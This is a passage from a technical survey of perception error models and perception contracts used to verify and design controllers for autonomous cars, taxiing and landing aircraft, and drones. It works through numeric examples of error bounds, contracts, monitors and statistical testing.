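| True distance d | Estimate d̂ | Error e |
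|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 19 m | −1 m |
| 24 m | 20 m | −4 m |
| 28 m | 25 m | −3 m |
| 32 m | 26 m | −6 m |

A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means, which groups nearby points, has put the four together. The cluster's domain is the smallest interval that contains their distances, from 20 m to 32 m. The lower bound is a straight line, low(d) = Ad + B, that passes above none of the errors:

- 20A + B ≤ −1
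- 24A + B ≤ −4
- 28A + B ≤ −3
- 32A + B ≤ −6

Many lines satisfy these conditions, including useless ones far below the points. A natural choice is the line with the smallest total gap to the points, which is the one that maximises 104A + 4B. Maximising a weighted sum under linear conditions is a linear program, and standard software solves it instantly. The best line here touches the points at 24 m and 32 m. Its slope is (−6 + 4)/(32 − 24) = −0.25, which gives:

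low(d) = 2 − 0.25d

At 20 m, this line is at −3, below the recorded error of −1. At 28 m, it is at −5, below the recorded −3. The upper bound works the same way with the inequalities reversed. It touches the points at 20 m and 28 m:

up(d) = 4 − 0.25d

Adding these errors to the initial guess, d̂ = d, completes the model for this cluster:

d̂ ∈ [0.75d + 2, 0.75d + 4], for d from 20 m to 32 m

When the cones are 30 m away, the estimate can therefore be anything from 24.5 m to 26.5 m. Ghosh and colleagues form clusters from states and estimates together but define each domain by the states alone, so domains can overlap. A state in several domains gets all of their error ranges.

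### Lane keeping

The first case study is a car that has to stay in its lane on a straight road in the Webots simulator. It measures its heading accurately but estimates its offset from the lane centre with a camera and conventional image processing. The steering command is a weighted sum of the heading error θ and the estimated offset d̂:

u = p₁θ + p₂d̂

The car starts at 15 to 25 km/h, up to 0.4 m from the centre and up to 0.25 radians (14°) off the road's direction. It must stay within 1 m of the centre, and within 4 seconds it must be no more than 0.3 m from the centre and 0.1 radians off the road's direction.

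When the model assumed perfect perception, the search returned p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8. Many random simulations revealed no fault in this controller, but VerifAI found counterexamples. These showed that the offset estimate was accurate when the car was near the centre and pointing straight ahead, but could be far off otherwise. In the fifth iteration, the procedure arrived at p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63, and VerifAI found no more counterexamples, according to a poster about the project by Ghosh and colleagues. The final model used data from only 11 unsafe runs.

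The final gains help because they make the controller rely mainly on the heading, which the car measures well. Suppose the car is on the centreline, but the module places it 0.5 m to one side. If we ignore sideways movement, the car turns until the two terms of the steering command cancel, at a heading error of 0.5 × p₂/p₁ radians. This is 46° with the first gains but less than 5° with the final ones.

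### Braking for cones

In the second case study, a broken-down car blocks two lanes, and cones warn approaching drivers. A neural network draws a box around the cones it detects, and the size of the box gives the estimated distance d̂. If the network detects no cone, d̂ is infinite. The approaching car must stop before the cones without braking so sharply that a car behind hits it.

Ghosh and colleagues wrote a control law with two parameters, p₁ and p₂. Once the network has detected the cones, the car slows to speed p₂ and ignores the estimated distance d̂ as long as it is greater than p₁. When d̂ is at or below p₁, the car brakes at v²/(2d̂), the deceleration that stops it exactly at the estimated position.

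The first parameters were p₁ = 25 m and p₂ = 7.02 m/s. In the counterexamples, the estimate fell below 25 m while the cones were still much farther away, so the car braked hard and the car behind hit it. For example, a car going 10 m/s, 40 m from the cones, needs to brake at 1.25 m/s². If the estimate is 20 m, the car brakes twice as hard.

VerifAI found only a few counterexamples to the second controller, all with the broken-down car close in colour to the cones. It found none to the third controller, which had p₁ = 16.5 m and p₂ = 7.6 m/s. The final model, built from 40 counterexamples, showed that the network could miss the cones entirely from more than 35.2 m away.

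The four invented points show the effect of the new threshold. With p₁ = 25 m, the car would act on some of the faulty estimates in that cluster. With p₁ = 16.5 m, it would ignore all of them, because the lowest estimate the cluster allows is 17 m. Braking later still leaves enough room, since the car needs 11.6 m to stop from 7.6 m/s at its maximum deceleration of 2.5 m/s², about 5 m less than the threshold.

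The car behind appears in the simulator but not in the model, where the only requirement is to stop before the cones. A car that brakes too early still meets this requirement, so the requirement alone does not lead the search to lower p₁. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they needed domain expertise to design a control law that avoids the rear-end collision. The procedure was therefore less automatic than it appears from the four steps.

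### Gaps in the model

Safety in the model carries over to the simulator only if the model allows every estimate the real module can produce there. With finite data, the model is not an over-approximation of the simulator, although the poster by Ghosh and colleagues describes it as one, because it assumes zero error outside the clusters. In the invented example, the estimate at 32 m can be anything from 26 m to 28 m, but at 33 m the model allows only 33 m. This is because the data end there, not because the camera and the network improve at that distance.

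Even inside a cluster, the lines are guaranteed to enclose only the recorded points. If another image taken at 24 m produced an estimate of 19 m, its error of −5 m would fall below the lower bound of −4 m.

The data also come only from unsafe runs, so the model omits errors that occurred only in safe runs, even though the next controller may fail under them. Ghosh and colleagues accept this because it keeps the model small and makes it accurate only where errors cause harm. But the reliability of the final controller is then limited by that of the last search for counterexamples.

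An engineer could reduce these gaps with little extra work. One option is to replace the zero outside the clusters with a default margin of error, although a wide margin may leave no working controller. Another is to run the finished controller in new random scenarios, which gives an upper limit on its failure rate, and to count how often the real estimates fall outside the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) builds such a check into the loop. Its verifier also works from sampled behaviour, but the loop ends only when the controller meets its specification with a chosen probability and confidence.

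The method also depends on experts, who choose the model's variables, its safety requirement and its equations of motion. The braking model includes distance and speed but not the colour of the broken-down car, so it has to treat the errors caused by orange cars as possible even when the car is blue. Adding colour would make the model more precise but would also make the search for a controller harder. If the equations of motion are wrong, the loop cannot correct them, because it only updates the perception part of the model.

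A report of failure may mean that no safe controller exists, that the model is too coarse, or that the gradient-based search missed a solution.

### Errors that depend on the state

Despite these weaknesses, the method needs little data and works with perception modules of any size, including ones without a neural network. But it needs more simulation than the 11 and 40 counterexamples suggest, because a falsifier usually makes many safe runs for every unsafe one it finds. The model is also easy to interpret, so an engineer can see the distances and headings at which perception fails, then decide whether to add a sensor, collect images or change the controller.

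Its most important advantage is that the errors depend on the state. A model with one worst-case error for all states would have to allow 6 m in either direction for the four invented points, so the estimate could always be 6 m too long. The braking law stops the car where the estimate reaches zero, which would then be 6 m beyond the start of the cones. No choice of p₁ would prevent the collision, and the only safe p₂ would be zero, which makes the car stop as soon as it detects a cone. The procedure would probably report failure, although none of the recorded estimates was too long.

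A range from −6 m to −1 m would avoid this problem, but it would allow an estimate of 4 m when the cones are 10 m away. The car would then brake at full force unnecessarily, even if the real module is accurate at 10 m. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses separate error bounds for different regions of the state space, but it derives them from labelled data and gives them a confidence level.

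Other successors model the reverse direction, from estimate to true state. A controller receives an estimate and has to act on what the true state might be, so *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) maps each estimate to a set that should contain the true value. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022), Sun, Musavi and colleagues compute such sets with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty with each prediction. Like Ghosh and colleagues, they improve the error model and the controller together, but their controller provably tolerates every state in the computed set. The proof assumes that the true state is in the set, which holds only with high confidence. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) keeps the direction from state to estimate and chooses the size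 of each set so that the loop is provably safe.

### Perception error models in driving simulation

Developers often test driving software with perfect perception. *Patronus* (2026), a system that combines rules with AI models to handle rare traffic situations, reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator, even pedestrians hidden behind parked trucks. Its developers therefore treat their test scores as an upper bound on performance with real sensors, and plan to add noise and hidden objects.

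A perception error model is a more realistic way to add such noise. Like the model of Ghosh and colleagues, it replaces the camera and the network together. But it draws one estimate at random instead of returning the set of all possible estimates. A set is suited to worst-case arguments, and a probability distribution to estimating how often failures happen. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define it as:

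PEM(W) ≈ W + ε

W is the list of surrounding objects with their true properties, and ε is the error that the sensors and the perception software add. Piazzoni and colleagues chose the errors by hand in their 2020 simulations. For the newer model, they learned the errors from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They replayed the sensor recordings through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the dataset's labels.

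The model divides the car's surroundings into sectors of 30° and rings 10 m wide, with four levels of visibility for each zone. It has seven parameters in each zone. Five describe the error in an object's position, and the other two are the probability that a detected object stays detected in the next frame and the probability that a missed object reappears. Zones with little data use values from neighbouring zones.

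Unlike a detection rate, the two detection parameters capture how long gaps in detection last. Suppose a detected object has a 0.75 probability of still being detected in the next frame, and a missed object has a 0.75 probability of reappearing. The detection rate is 75%, and a gap lasts 1.3 frames on average. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.15, the detection rate is still 75%, but the average gap lasts 6.7 frames.

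Piazzoni and colleagues built one model each for camera data, LiDAR data and all sensors combined, then ran 500 simulations of each model in three scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 m of a pedestrian or vehicle.

| Scenario | Camera | LiDAR | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
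| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. It failed because its position estimates were so poor that the driving software did not predict a collision. The third scenario was safer than the first because the vehicle ahead made the car drive more slowly. These results apply to a hypothetical car that combines Apollo's software with the sensors used for nuScenes. Even 500 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6%.

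### How well error models imitate perception

An error model is valid if the car behaves with it as it would with the real perception module. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that confirming this for a model built from road data would require physical tests. The comparison is easier in a simulator, where the same car can run with either the real module or its replacement. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for a LiDAR detector in CARLA, using a scenario in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a parked car.

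| Source of the estimates | Strongest braking, share of maximum | Average distance from the path driven with the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 100% | – |
| Neural error model | 100% | 0.4 m |
| Predicted misses, exact positions | 52% | 1.6 m |
| Same error distribution in every state | 38% | 4.9 m |
| Ground truth | 9% | 4.9 m |

The neural model predicts errors from each object's position, speed, size and visibility. The simpler model in the fourth row adds random errors that have the right average size but do not depend on the state. With the simpler model, the car drove much as it did with perfect perception. Sadeghi and colleagues think this is because the simpler model includes no missed detections, and late detection is the main danger in this scenario. Assuming the worst-case error in every state makes perception look worse than it is, but assuming a typical error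 instead can hide failures that matter, such as missed detections.

On a larger set of routes with another detector, the car hit 60 vehicles with the real detector, 63 with the neural model and 23 with the ground truth. These totals overstate how closely the model matched the real detector, since the median time between collisions was 41 seconds with the real detector and 63 seconds with the model. The model was still much closer to the real detector than the ground truth was, at 471 seconds. In the first test, the simulation ran about 20 times faster with the model than with the real detector.

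The neural model also never produced false alarms. The real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which disrupted the planner. The car completed 82% of its routes on average with the real detector, compared with 94% with the model. The model of Piazzoni and colleagues has the same limitation, because it only adds errors to objects that exist. An engineer using either model would not discover that a car brakes for obstacles that aren't there.

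Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues address this in *EMPERROR* (2024) with a transformer that processes the whole scene at once and can add objects that aren't there. They trained it to imitate three camera-based detectors on nuScenes. It reproduced the detectors' precision 15% to 32% more closely than the best simpler model. The match was clearly worse without the part that generates false alarms.

They then searched the model for plausible errors that would make a planner cause a collision. For one detector, the planned path led to a collision in 3.2% of scenes with the real detections, 3.4% with the model's most likely output and 6.2% with the errors found by the search. These harmful errors were no larger than the detector's usual ones. The test covered only the next three seconds of each plan, so it did not show how a wrong estimate affects later images.

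Simpler ways of adding errors remain common. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts false perception outputs into a driving simulation without modelling the component that would cause them. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) injects errors and records how they spread from perception to later modules. These methods can show which errors a car tolerates, but not how often a particular camera and network would make them.

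### Rare and repeated errors

The probabilities in an error model matter most when an engineer uses the model to estimate a failure rate. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) builds a model of a camera-based detector from 37,498 labelled obstacles in real traffic images. The model uses an obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility to predict whether the detector will miss it. In the simulated test, a car follows another at 70 km/h and must brake when the car ahead stops.

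In 10,000 ordinary simulations, the car never came within 2 m of the one ahead, the distance that counted as a crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy used importance sampling to make missed detections more frequent at dangerous distances, and about half of those runs ended in a crash. After correcting for this change, they estimated 5 crashes in 10¹⁵ ordinary runs.

This number is not a reliable estimate of a real car's crash rate, because the calculation multiplies the probabilities of misses in successive frames as if each miss were independent of the last once the listed variables are known. In the paper's example, a detector that misses an obstacle in 1% of frames and runs at 20 frames a second has a chance of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, of missing it for a full second. But a detector that misses an unusual vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If there were one vehicle in a million that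 it missed in every frame, the crash rate would be about one in a million, or 200 million times the estimate.

Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their variables probably leave out relevant factors, such as the time of day, the weather and reflections from the road. Their model was only moderately good at predicting misses. Given one detected and one missed obstacle, it assigned the detected one a higher probability of detection about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

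Hidden causes are a problem for the clustered model too. If the counterexamples include an orange car, the model allows the resulting error in every frame, because a set doesn't limit how often an error repeats. This makes it more conservative than a probability distribution. But neither kind of model accounts for the effect of an orange car if the counterexamples don't include one.

### Designing a controller for random errors

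Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, use an error model for the same purpose as Ghosh and colleagues, to design the controller. In their model, perception switches at random between modes, such as detecting and missing the car ahead, and adds noise to each measurement:

y = C(i)x + D(i)ω

Here x is the deviation from the desired state, such as the right distance to the car ahead, y is the measurement, i is the current mode and ω is random noise. Given the switching rates and linear equations of motion, they use convex optimisation, which standard software can do reliably, to find a controller that is guaranteed to eventually keep the average squared deviation below a fixed limit. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a third kind of error, a bounded bias.

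This guarantee covers every run of the model, not just those a falsifier tried, but it only limits an average. If the average squared deviation in the gap is at most 1 m², the deviation can still exceed 5 m up to 4% of the time, which may be enough for a collision. The controller can use a different gain in each mode, so the software has to recognise when perception has missed something. It can do this when a car it has been following disappears from the data, but not when the perception module has never detected the obstacle.

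## Deriving what the perception module must deliver

Ghosh and colleagues measured a perception module's errors and then searched for a controller that tolerates them. Engineers can also start with the controller, calculate which perception errors the vehicle can tolerate, and turn the result into a requirement for the perception module. They can do this before anyone has trained a network.

### Tolerable errors in braking

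A car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The controller brakes in every frame in which the estimated distance is 46 m or less. A new estimate arrives every 0.05 seconds, and the car travels 1 m in that time.

Suppose the estimate is never more than 5 m too long. In the first frame where the true distance is 41 m or less, the estimate is at most 46 m, so the car brakes. The car was more than 41 m away one frame earlier, so it still has more than 40 m left, enough to stop. The brake stays on because the true distance keeps falling, so the estimate cannot rise above 46 m. With a 6 m overestimate, braking could start less than 40 m from the obstacle, and the car could hit it.

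An estimate that is too short only makes the car brake early. If every estimate is 10 m too short, the car starts braking 56 m from the obstacle and stops 16 m from it. That is uncomfortable but safe, unless the driver behind cannot stop in time, as in the example with the traffic cones.

The engineer can also use the calculation to find changes that would make a less accurate network acceptable. Raising the threshold from 46 m to 50 m increases the tolerable overestimate from 5 m to 9 m. Slowing to 15 m/s with the threshold still at 46 m increases it to almost 23 m, because the car then stops in 22.5 m and covers 0.75 m per frame.

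A fixed limit of 5 m is stricter than necessary in most states. The car can still stop as long as d ≥ v²/10. A step of full braking preserves this inequality because it shortens the remaining distance and the stopping distance equally. A step without braking shortens only the remaining distance, by v/20 metres. If d is at least v²/10 + v/20, the car can go one step without braking, so any estimate is safe, even if the module misses the obstacle. Otherwise, the estimate must be 46 m or less.

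| Speed | True distance | Safe estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 45 m | Any |
| 20 m/s | 40.5 m | Up to 46 m |
| 10 m/s | 12 m | Any |
| 10 m/s | 10.2 m | Up to 46 m |

In the last row, the module could overestimate the distance by almost 36 m without causing a collision. The states with d ≥ v²/10 form an invariant, a set that the system cannot leave in one step and therefore never leaves. To show that a whole drive is safe, the proof only has to check one step instead of following reachable sets through time.

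### The two conditions of a contract

A perception contract M assigns to each state s a set M(s) of acceptable estimates, like the right-hand column of the table. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- Conformance: the real estimate P(h(s, ξ)) lies in M(s), for every state s and all surroundings ξ in a stated range.
- Correctness: the closed loop stays safe if, at every step, perception can return any estimate in M(s).

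If both conditions hold, the real system is safe, because each of its runs is also a run of the loop with M in place of perception. Enlarging M(s) makes it easier for a network to conform but harder to keep the loop safe. If M(s) contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but the car may crash. Shrinking M(s) to only the true distance makes the loop safe, but then no network conforms.

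Correctness depends on the controller and the equations of motion, which involve a few variables and no images. Conformance has to hold only in states the system can reach. Those states depend in turn on the estimates, but Li and colleagues point out that a very crude over-approximation of the reachable states is enough to start with, which avoids circularity.

### Contracts for keeping in lane

In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, computed contracts for a small electric car that follows a 4 m wide lane at 2.8 m/s. LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, finds the lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels, and other software converts them into the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading error. Hsieh and colleagues considered offsets of up to 1.2 m and heading errors of up to 15°. They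 divided these states into a grid and treated each cell in three steps:

1. Run the perception software on simulated images from the cell, and fit a linear function that predicts the average estimate from the true values.
2. Use optimisation software to find how far the nearest unsafe estimate is from this average. An estimate is unsafe if the controller's response to it would violate the invariant.
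3. Accept every estimate that is closer to the average than that.

Hsieh and colleagues derived the centre of each set from the data and its size from the safety requirement, whereas Ghosh and colleagues fitted both to recorded errors. The calculation took 7 to 10 seconds per cell, and at most 23 minutes for the finest grid of 160 cells. Hsieh and colleagues then inserted the contract into the controller's C code and confirmed the invariant with CBMC, a tool that proves properties of programs.

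Conformance was measured on at least 300 images per cell, with three types of road in daylight and at dawn. On the finest grid, conformance exceeded 90% in several cells. It was also higher when the tests used only one type of road, because the estimates varied less.

Conformance was close to zero where the car was centred and pointing straight ahead, which is the safest position in the lane. The cause was the invariant, which required the combined error in offset and heading never to grow from one step to the next. A car that is exactly centred can meet this only if the estimate is perfect, which no network can achieve. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit, the problem near the centre disappeared. Conformance stayed low where the car was at the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, which is dangerous. Low conformance can therefore be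 caused by the requirement, and an engineer should check this before retraining the network.

Because these sets are round, they can extend only as far as the nearest unsafe estimate, so they exclude safe estimates that lie farther away in other directions. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) use decision trees of linear inequalities, which can follow an irregular boundary. They build the trees by counterexample-guided synthesis. Each tree must accept every safe pair of true state and estimate in the data, and a solver searches for accepted pairs that would violate the invariant.

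One of their contracts covers a car that is 0.6 m to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing back towards it. With a as the error in the offset in metres and b as the error in the heading in radians, its main branch accepts an estimate if:

a + b < 0.163 and b < 0.132

Positive errors make the controller steer further left, away from the centre. Negative errors have no limit in this branch, just as underestimates have none in the braking example. Another branch allows somewhat larger positive errors if the heading meets an extra condition. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, although people can read them.

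They compared both methods on the lane-keeping car. Every estimate in the training data preserved the invariant in the table's safe cells, but some estimates in the other cells did not.

| | Round sets | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a contract | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average time per cell | 5.3 s | 94 s |
| Safe estimates included, safe cells | 94.7% | 100% |
| Safe estimates included, other cells | 50.9% | 100% |

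The trees describe the safe estimates much more completely but take about 18 times as long. When the car's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s, a version with more features found contracts for all 40 cells, taking about 5 minutes per safe cell and 15 minutes for each of the others. For a robot driving between crop rows, the same version took about 3 seconds per safe cell and 18 minutes for each of the others.

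On new images from simulated drives, the trees in the table's safe cells correctly separated safe from unsafe estimates in 99.9% of cases, compared with only about 80% in the other cells. These figures count an unsafe estimate as a success if the tree rejects it, so they are not conformance rates. Because of rounding and approximation, the solver sometimes returned only counterexamples that the contract already excluded. Astorga and colleagues then accepted the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it.

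### From a contract to a design domain

A grid is practical for two state variables but not for six. With ten divisions per variable, six variables give a million cells, which would take about 81 days at 7 seconds each. Li and colleagues avoid the grid by fitting one contract to the whole region and changing the conditions it has to cover:

1. Sample states and conditions, run the perception software on them, and fit the average estimate together with a radius that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
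2. Compute the reachable set of the loop with this contract in place of perception.
3. If the reachable set stays within the required region, stop and return the contract. If it lies entirely outside at some step, return the starting states as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the starting states, remove conditions under which the estimates are far from the truth, and go back to step 1.

The remaining conditions form an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. This domain follows from the safety requirement and the measured errors, whereas engineers often write such domains from experience.

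Li and colleagues applied the procedure to two simulated aircraft, an aeroplane and a drone. The aeroplane approaches a runway from 2.3 km away and uses a neural network to find reference points on the runway. The drone flies through a series of gates and estimates its position by combining each image with earlier ones.

| | Aeroplane landing | Drone through gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
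| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on sampled states | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs inside the domain | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside the domain | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The landing domain has an irregular shape. The procedure removed most conditions with very weak or very strong ambient light. It also removed a region where ambient light was nearly normal but the sun shone from certain angles, because glare on the runway hid the reference points. With the sun at the same angles but weaker ambient light, perception worked well because the sun made up for the missing light. A domain that lists a separate range for each variable would either include the glare or exclude usable conditions.

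The conformance rates weaken the safety result considerably. The proof covers a run only as long as every estimate lies within the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates, about 14 per landing, fell outside it. All 30 aeroplanes still landed safely, and only one run left the computed reachable set, so isolated violations seem to do little harm here. But this evidence is from simulation and is not part of the proof, and 30 safe landings alone are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. For the drone, more than a quarter of the sampled estimates lay outside the contract.

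For another set of starting positions, the landing procedure reported a counterexample, a group of states and conditions from which it predicted failure. All 30 simulations from that group violated the requirement.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reachable set with a Lyapunov function V(s), which measures how far the system is from where it should be. The contract is correct if V decreases for every estimate in M(s), in every state outside a small target region. This proves that the aeroplane converges to its planned path, a stronger result than staying within bounds. The target region is necessary because even a small error close to the path can push the aeroplane away from it, as it did for the car in the centre of the lane. For landing, the region corresponds to a deviation of 3.6 m.

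To check the condition, the procedure divides the states into small cells and uses linear bound propagation to bound the rate of change of V in each. If the check fails anywhere outside the target region, the procedure shrinks the set of conditions and fits a new contract. The procedure found contracts and domains for rendered images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varying light and snow. The lighting and snow in the Google Earth images are artificial.

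### Assuming the worst about perception

All of these contracts use data from a particular network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the requirement without any network or images. It computes the weakest assumption, which describes exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the system safe. A network satisfies this assumption exactly when the system is safe with that network.

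Their example is TaxiNet, the taxiing system that Fremont and colleagues tested. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35° of the taxiway's direction. The derivation has four steps:

1. Describe the controller and the aircraft's motion as a machine with a finite number of states.
2. Check that this machine is safe with perfect perception, so that any later failure must come from perception errors.
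3. Let perception return any estimate in any state, and find all sequences of estimates that lead to a violation.
4. Remove those sequences. The ones that remain form the weakest assumption.

The simplest version divides the offset into left, centre and right, and the heading into left, straight and right. This gives nine possible estimates. At each step, the controller steers left, right or straight.

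| True state | Safe commands | Safe estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | All | All 9 |
| Right, pointing straight | Straight or left | 6 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 of 9 |

In the last row, the aircraft is between 2.7 m and 8 m right of the centreline and pointing at least 11.7° to the right, so it has to steer left. The controller steers left for three estimates: the correct one, "centre, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight". The network can therefore get either the offset or the heading wrong by one interval, but not both.

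Each row gives a test that a developer can run on one labelled image at a time. The test is easier to pass than one that requires the correct answer, because it allows harmless errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the same relaxed target in training, and their industrial partner uses these specifications to help define the network's requirements.

The complete assumption can also run on board as a monitor. The aircraft's true state is not available on board, so Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a version that refers only to the estimates. For the nine-estimate model, this monitor has seven states, one for each combination of offset and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. It can work without the true state because the model has a known starting point and no randomness, so the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine where the aircraft must be. On a real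 taxiway, wind and tyre slip would make the position uncertain. The monitor would then have to allow for several possible positions and reject more estimates, and in the worst case it would accept no sequence of estimates.

Computing the monitor on a laptop took less than 0.1 seconds with 3 offset intervals, 2.9 seconds with 51, and 81.5 seconds with 101. The network's size does not affect these times, but their steep rise suggests that finer intervals or additional state variables would quickly make the computation very slow. The result also holds only for the simplified motion. In the nine-estimate model, a single turn from the centre carries the aircraft into the next interval. An engineer would have to show that such a model covers everything the real aircraft can do.

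With the monitor in place, safety in the model no longer depends on the quality of the network, but a poor network will trigger the monitor often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated how often by running two versions of the network on 11,108 images and combining the error rates with the model. For both versions, the probability that the monitor rejects an estimate approached 1 as the journey got longer, although it rose much more slowly for the more accurate version. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop when the monitor rejects an estimate, but for a landing aircraft or a car on a motorway, the engineer must design and verify another safe response.

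Păsăreanu and colleagues criticise the method of Hsieh and colleagues because it measures how closely the real network matches the contract but gives no strong guarantee for the system. The criticism is fair, but their own guarantee is equally conditional without the monitor. Designers must therefore accept either interruptions from the monitor or a small, measured rate of violations. Data also help to direct effort because they show where a network fails, while the weakest assumption treats every possible error alike.

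### Why conformance remains a matter of testing

Conformance, unlike correctness, depends on which images a real camera can take in each state, and no formula specifies those images. Astorga and colleagues therefore consider conformance impossible to prove for a real environment. Engineers can only run the module on images with known ground truth and count how many estimates fall outside the contract. Statistical methods can then turn that count into a guarantee with a stated confidence.

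A surrogate camera partly avoids this problem, though the proof then covers only generated images. Conformance becomes a verification query like those in the competition benchmark that includes an image generator, with M(s) as the set of acceptable outputs. The query involves only one pass through the network, and the contract's invariant covers the rest of the drive, so the bounds do not accumulate from step to step.

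Checking estimates against a contract also catches errors that a test of the vehicle's safety can miss. Astorga and colleagues describe a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road. LaneNet detected only two lanes, so the controller placed the car in the left one and did not steer right. At low speed, the car still satisfied the invariant, so a test that checked only its path would have passed. At a higher speed, the same estimate would have violated the invariant. Their contract covers the whole range of speeds, so the estimate violates it even when the car is driving slowly.

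This check takes about 3 milliseconds, but it needs the true position, so it is suited to simulators and test tracks with extra sensors, not to ordinary roads.

### When the true state is unknown

On the road, the car has only the estimated distance. Suppose tests show that a braking module's estimates range from 3 m too short to 8 m too long. When the module outputs 50 m, the true distance is between 42 m and 53 m. An inverse perception contract returns this set of possible distances. With one variable, finding the set takes only subtraction, but Li and colleagues consider it the main difficulty in using contracts at run time when a fitted contract has six or twelve variables.

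*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* avoids the inversion by learning the sets directly from pairs of estimates and true values. A small neural network outputs an ellipsoid for each estimate. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value. It also penalises unnecessarily large ones, because an ellipsoid that filled the whole room would always contain the true value but be useless.

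In the experiment, a real quadcopter had to land on a pad with a printed marker. Standard software, not a neural network, estimated the pad's position from the camera image. Most of the error came from camera images lagging behind the measurements of the quadcopter's own position. If the ellipsoid fitted inside the landing tolerance of 10 by 10 by 5 cm, the quadcopter landed. If not, it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and took another measurement. It landed safely in all 10 attempts, while a version that treated every estimate as correct failed in 9 of 10.

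The ellipsoids missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements, and computing one took about 3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi. The miss rate is only approximate, since the paper describes a test of about 300 measurements, in which even one miss would be 0.33%. More importantly, the miss rate rose step by step to 11.05% when the researchers increased the camera's lag without retraining. An inverse contract can therefore become unreliable after a change as small as a different buffer setting, without any sign in its output.

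Sets learned in this direction also depend on how often each situation occurs. Suppose an obstacle is present in 1% of frames and the module misses it in 1% of those. When the module reports a clear road, it is wrong only about once in 10,000 frames. An inverse contract could always answer "no obstacle" in these frames and have a very low average miss rate, yet it would be wrong in every frame where the module missed an obstacle. A contract from true state to estimate would expose the problem because it covers frames with an obstacle separately.

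Perception correction, the subject of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, changes the estimate before the controller uses it. In the braking example, the module overestimates the distance by up to 8 m, which exceeds the tolerance of 5 m. If the software replaces each estimate with the shortest distance in the set, an output of 50 m becomes 42 m, and the car brakes in time. However, the car also brakes earlier whenever the original estimate was accurate. For one variable, this correction has the same effect as raising the braking threshold from 46 m to 54 m.

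Correction is harder when no value is safe for every state in the set. If a taxiing aircraft could be near either edge of the taxiway, steering either way could be wrong. The controller then has to slow down or, as with the quadcopter, get a better measurement before acting.

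## Bounding perception error with labelled data

A contract specifies how much perception error a vehicle can tolerate, but engineers must still show how often the real module exceeds that limit. They can use labelled data in two ways. One is to estimate the probability of each perception error and from that compute how likely the vehicle is to reach an unsafe state. The other is to use conformal prediction to find a bound that the error rarely exceeds, then prove the vehicle safe for every error within that bound.

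### From counts to a failure probability

A confusion matrix counts how often a module returns each possible estimate in each true state. Here is an invented one for a taxiing aircraft that is either near the centre of the taxiway or near its edge:

| True position | Images | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Edge | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each estimate in that state. The engineer then adds the controller and the aircraft's motion. Suppose the controller goes straight when the estimate is "centre" and turns when it is "edge":

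- At the centre, a correct estimate keeps the aircraft there. A wrong one makes it turn needlessly and end up at the edge.
- At the edge, a correct estimate brings the aircraft back to the centre. After a wrong one, it leaves the taxiway.

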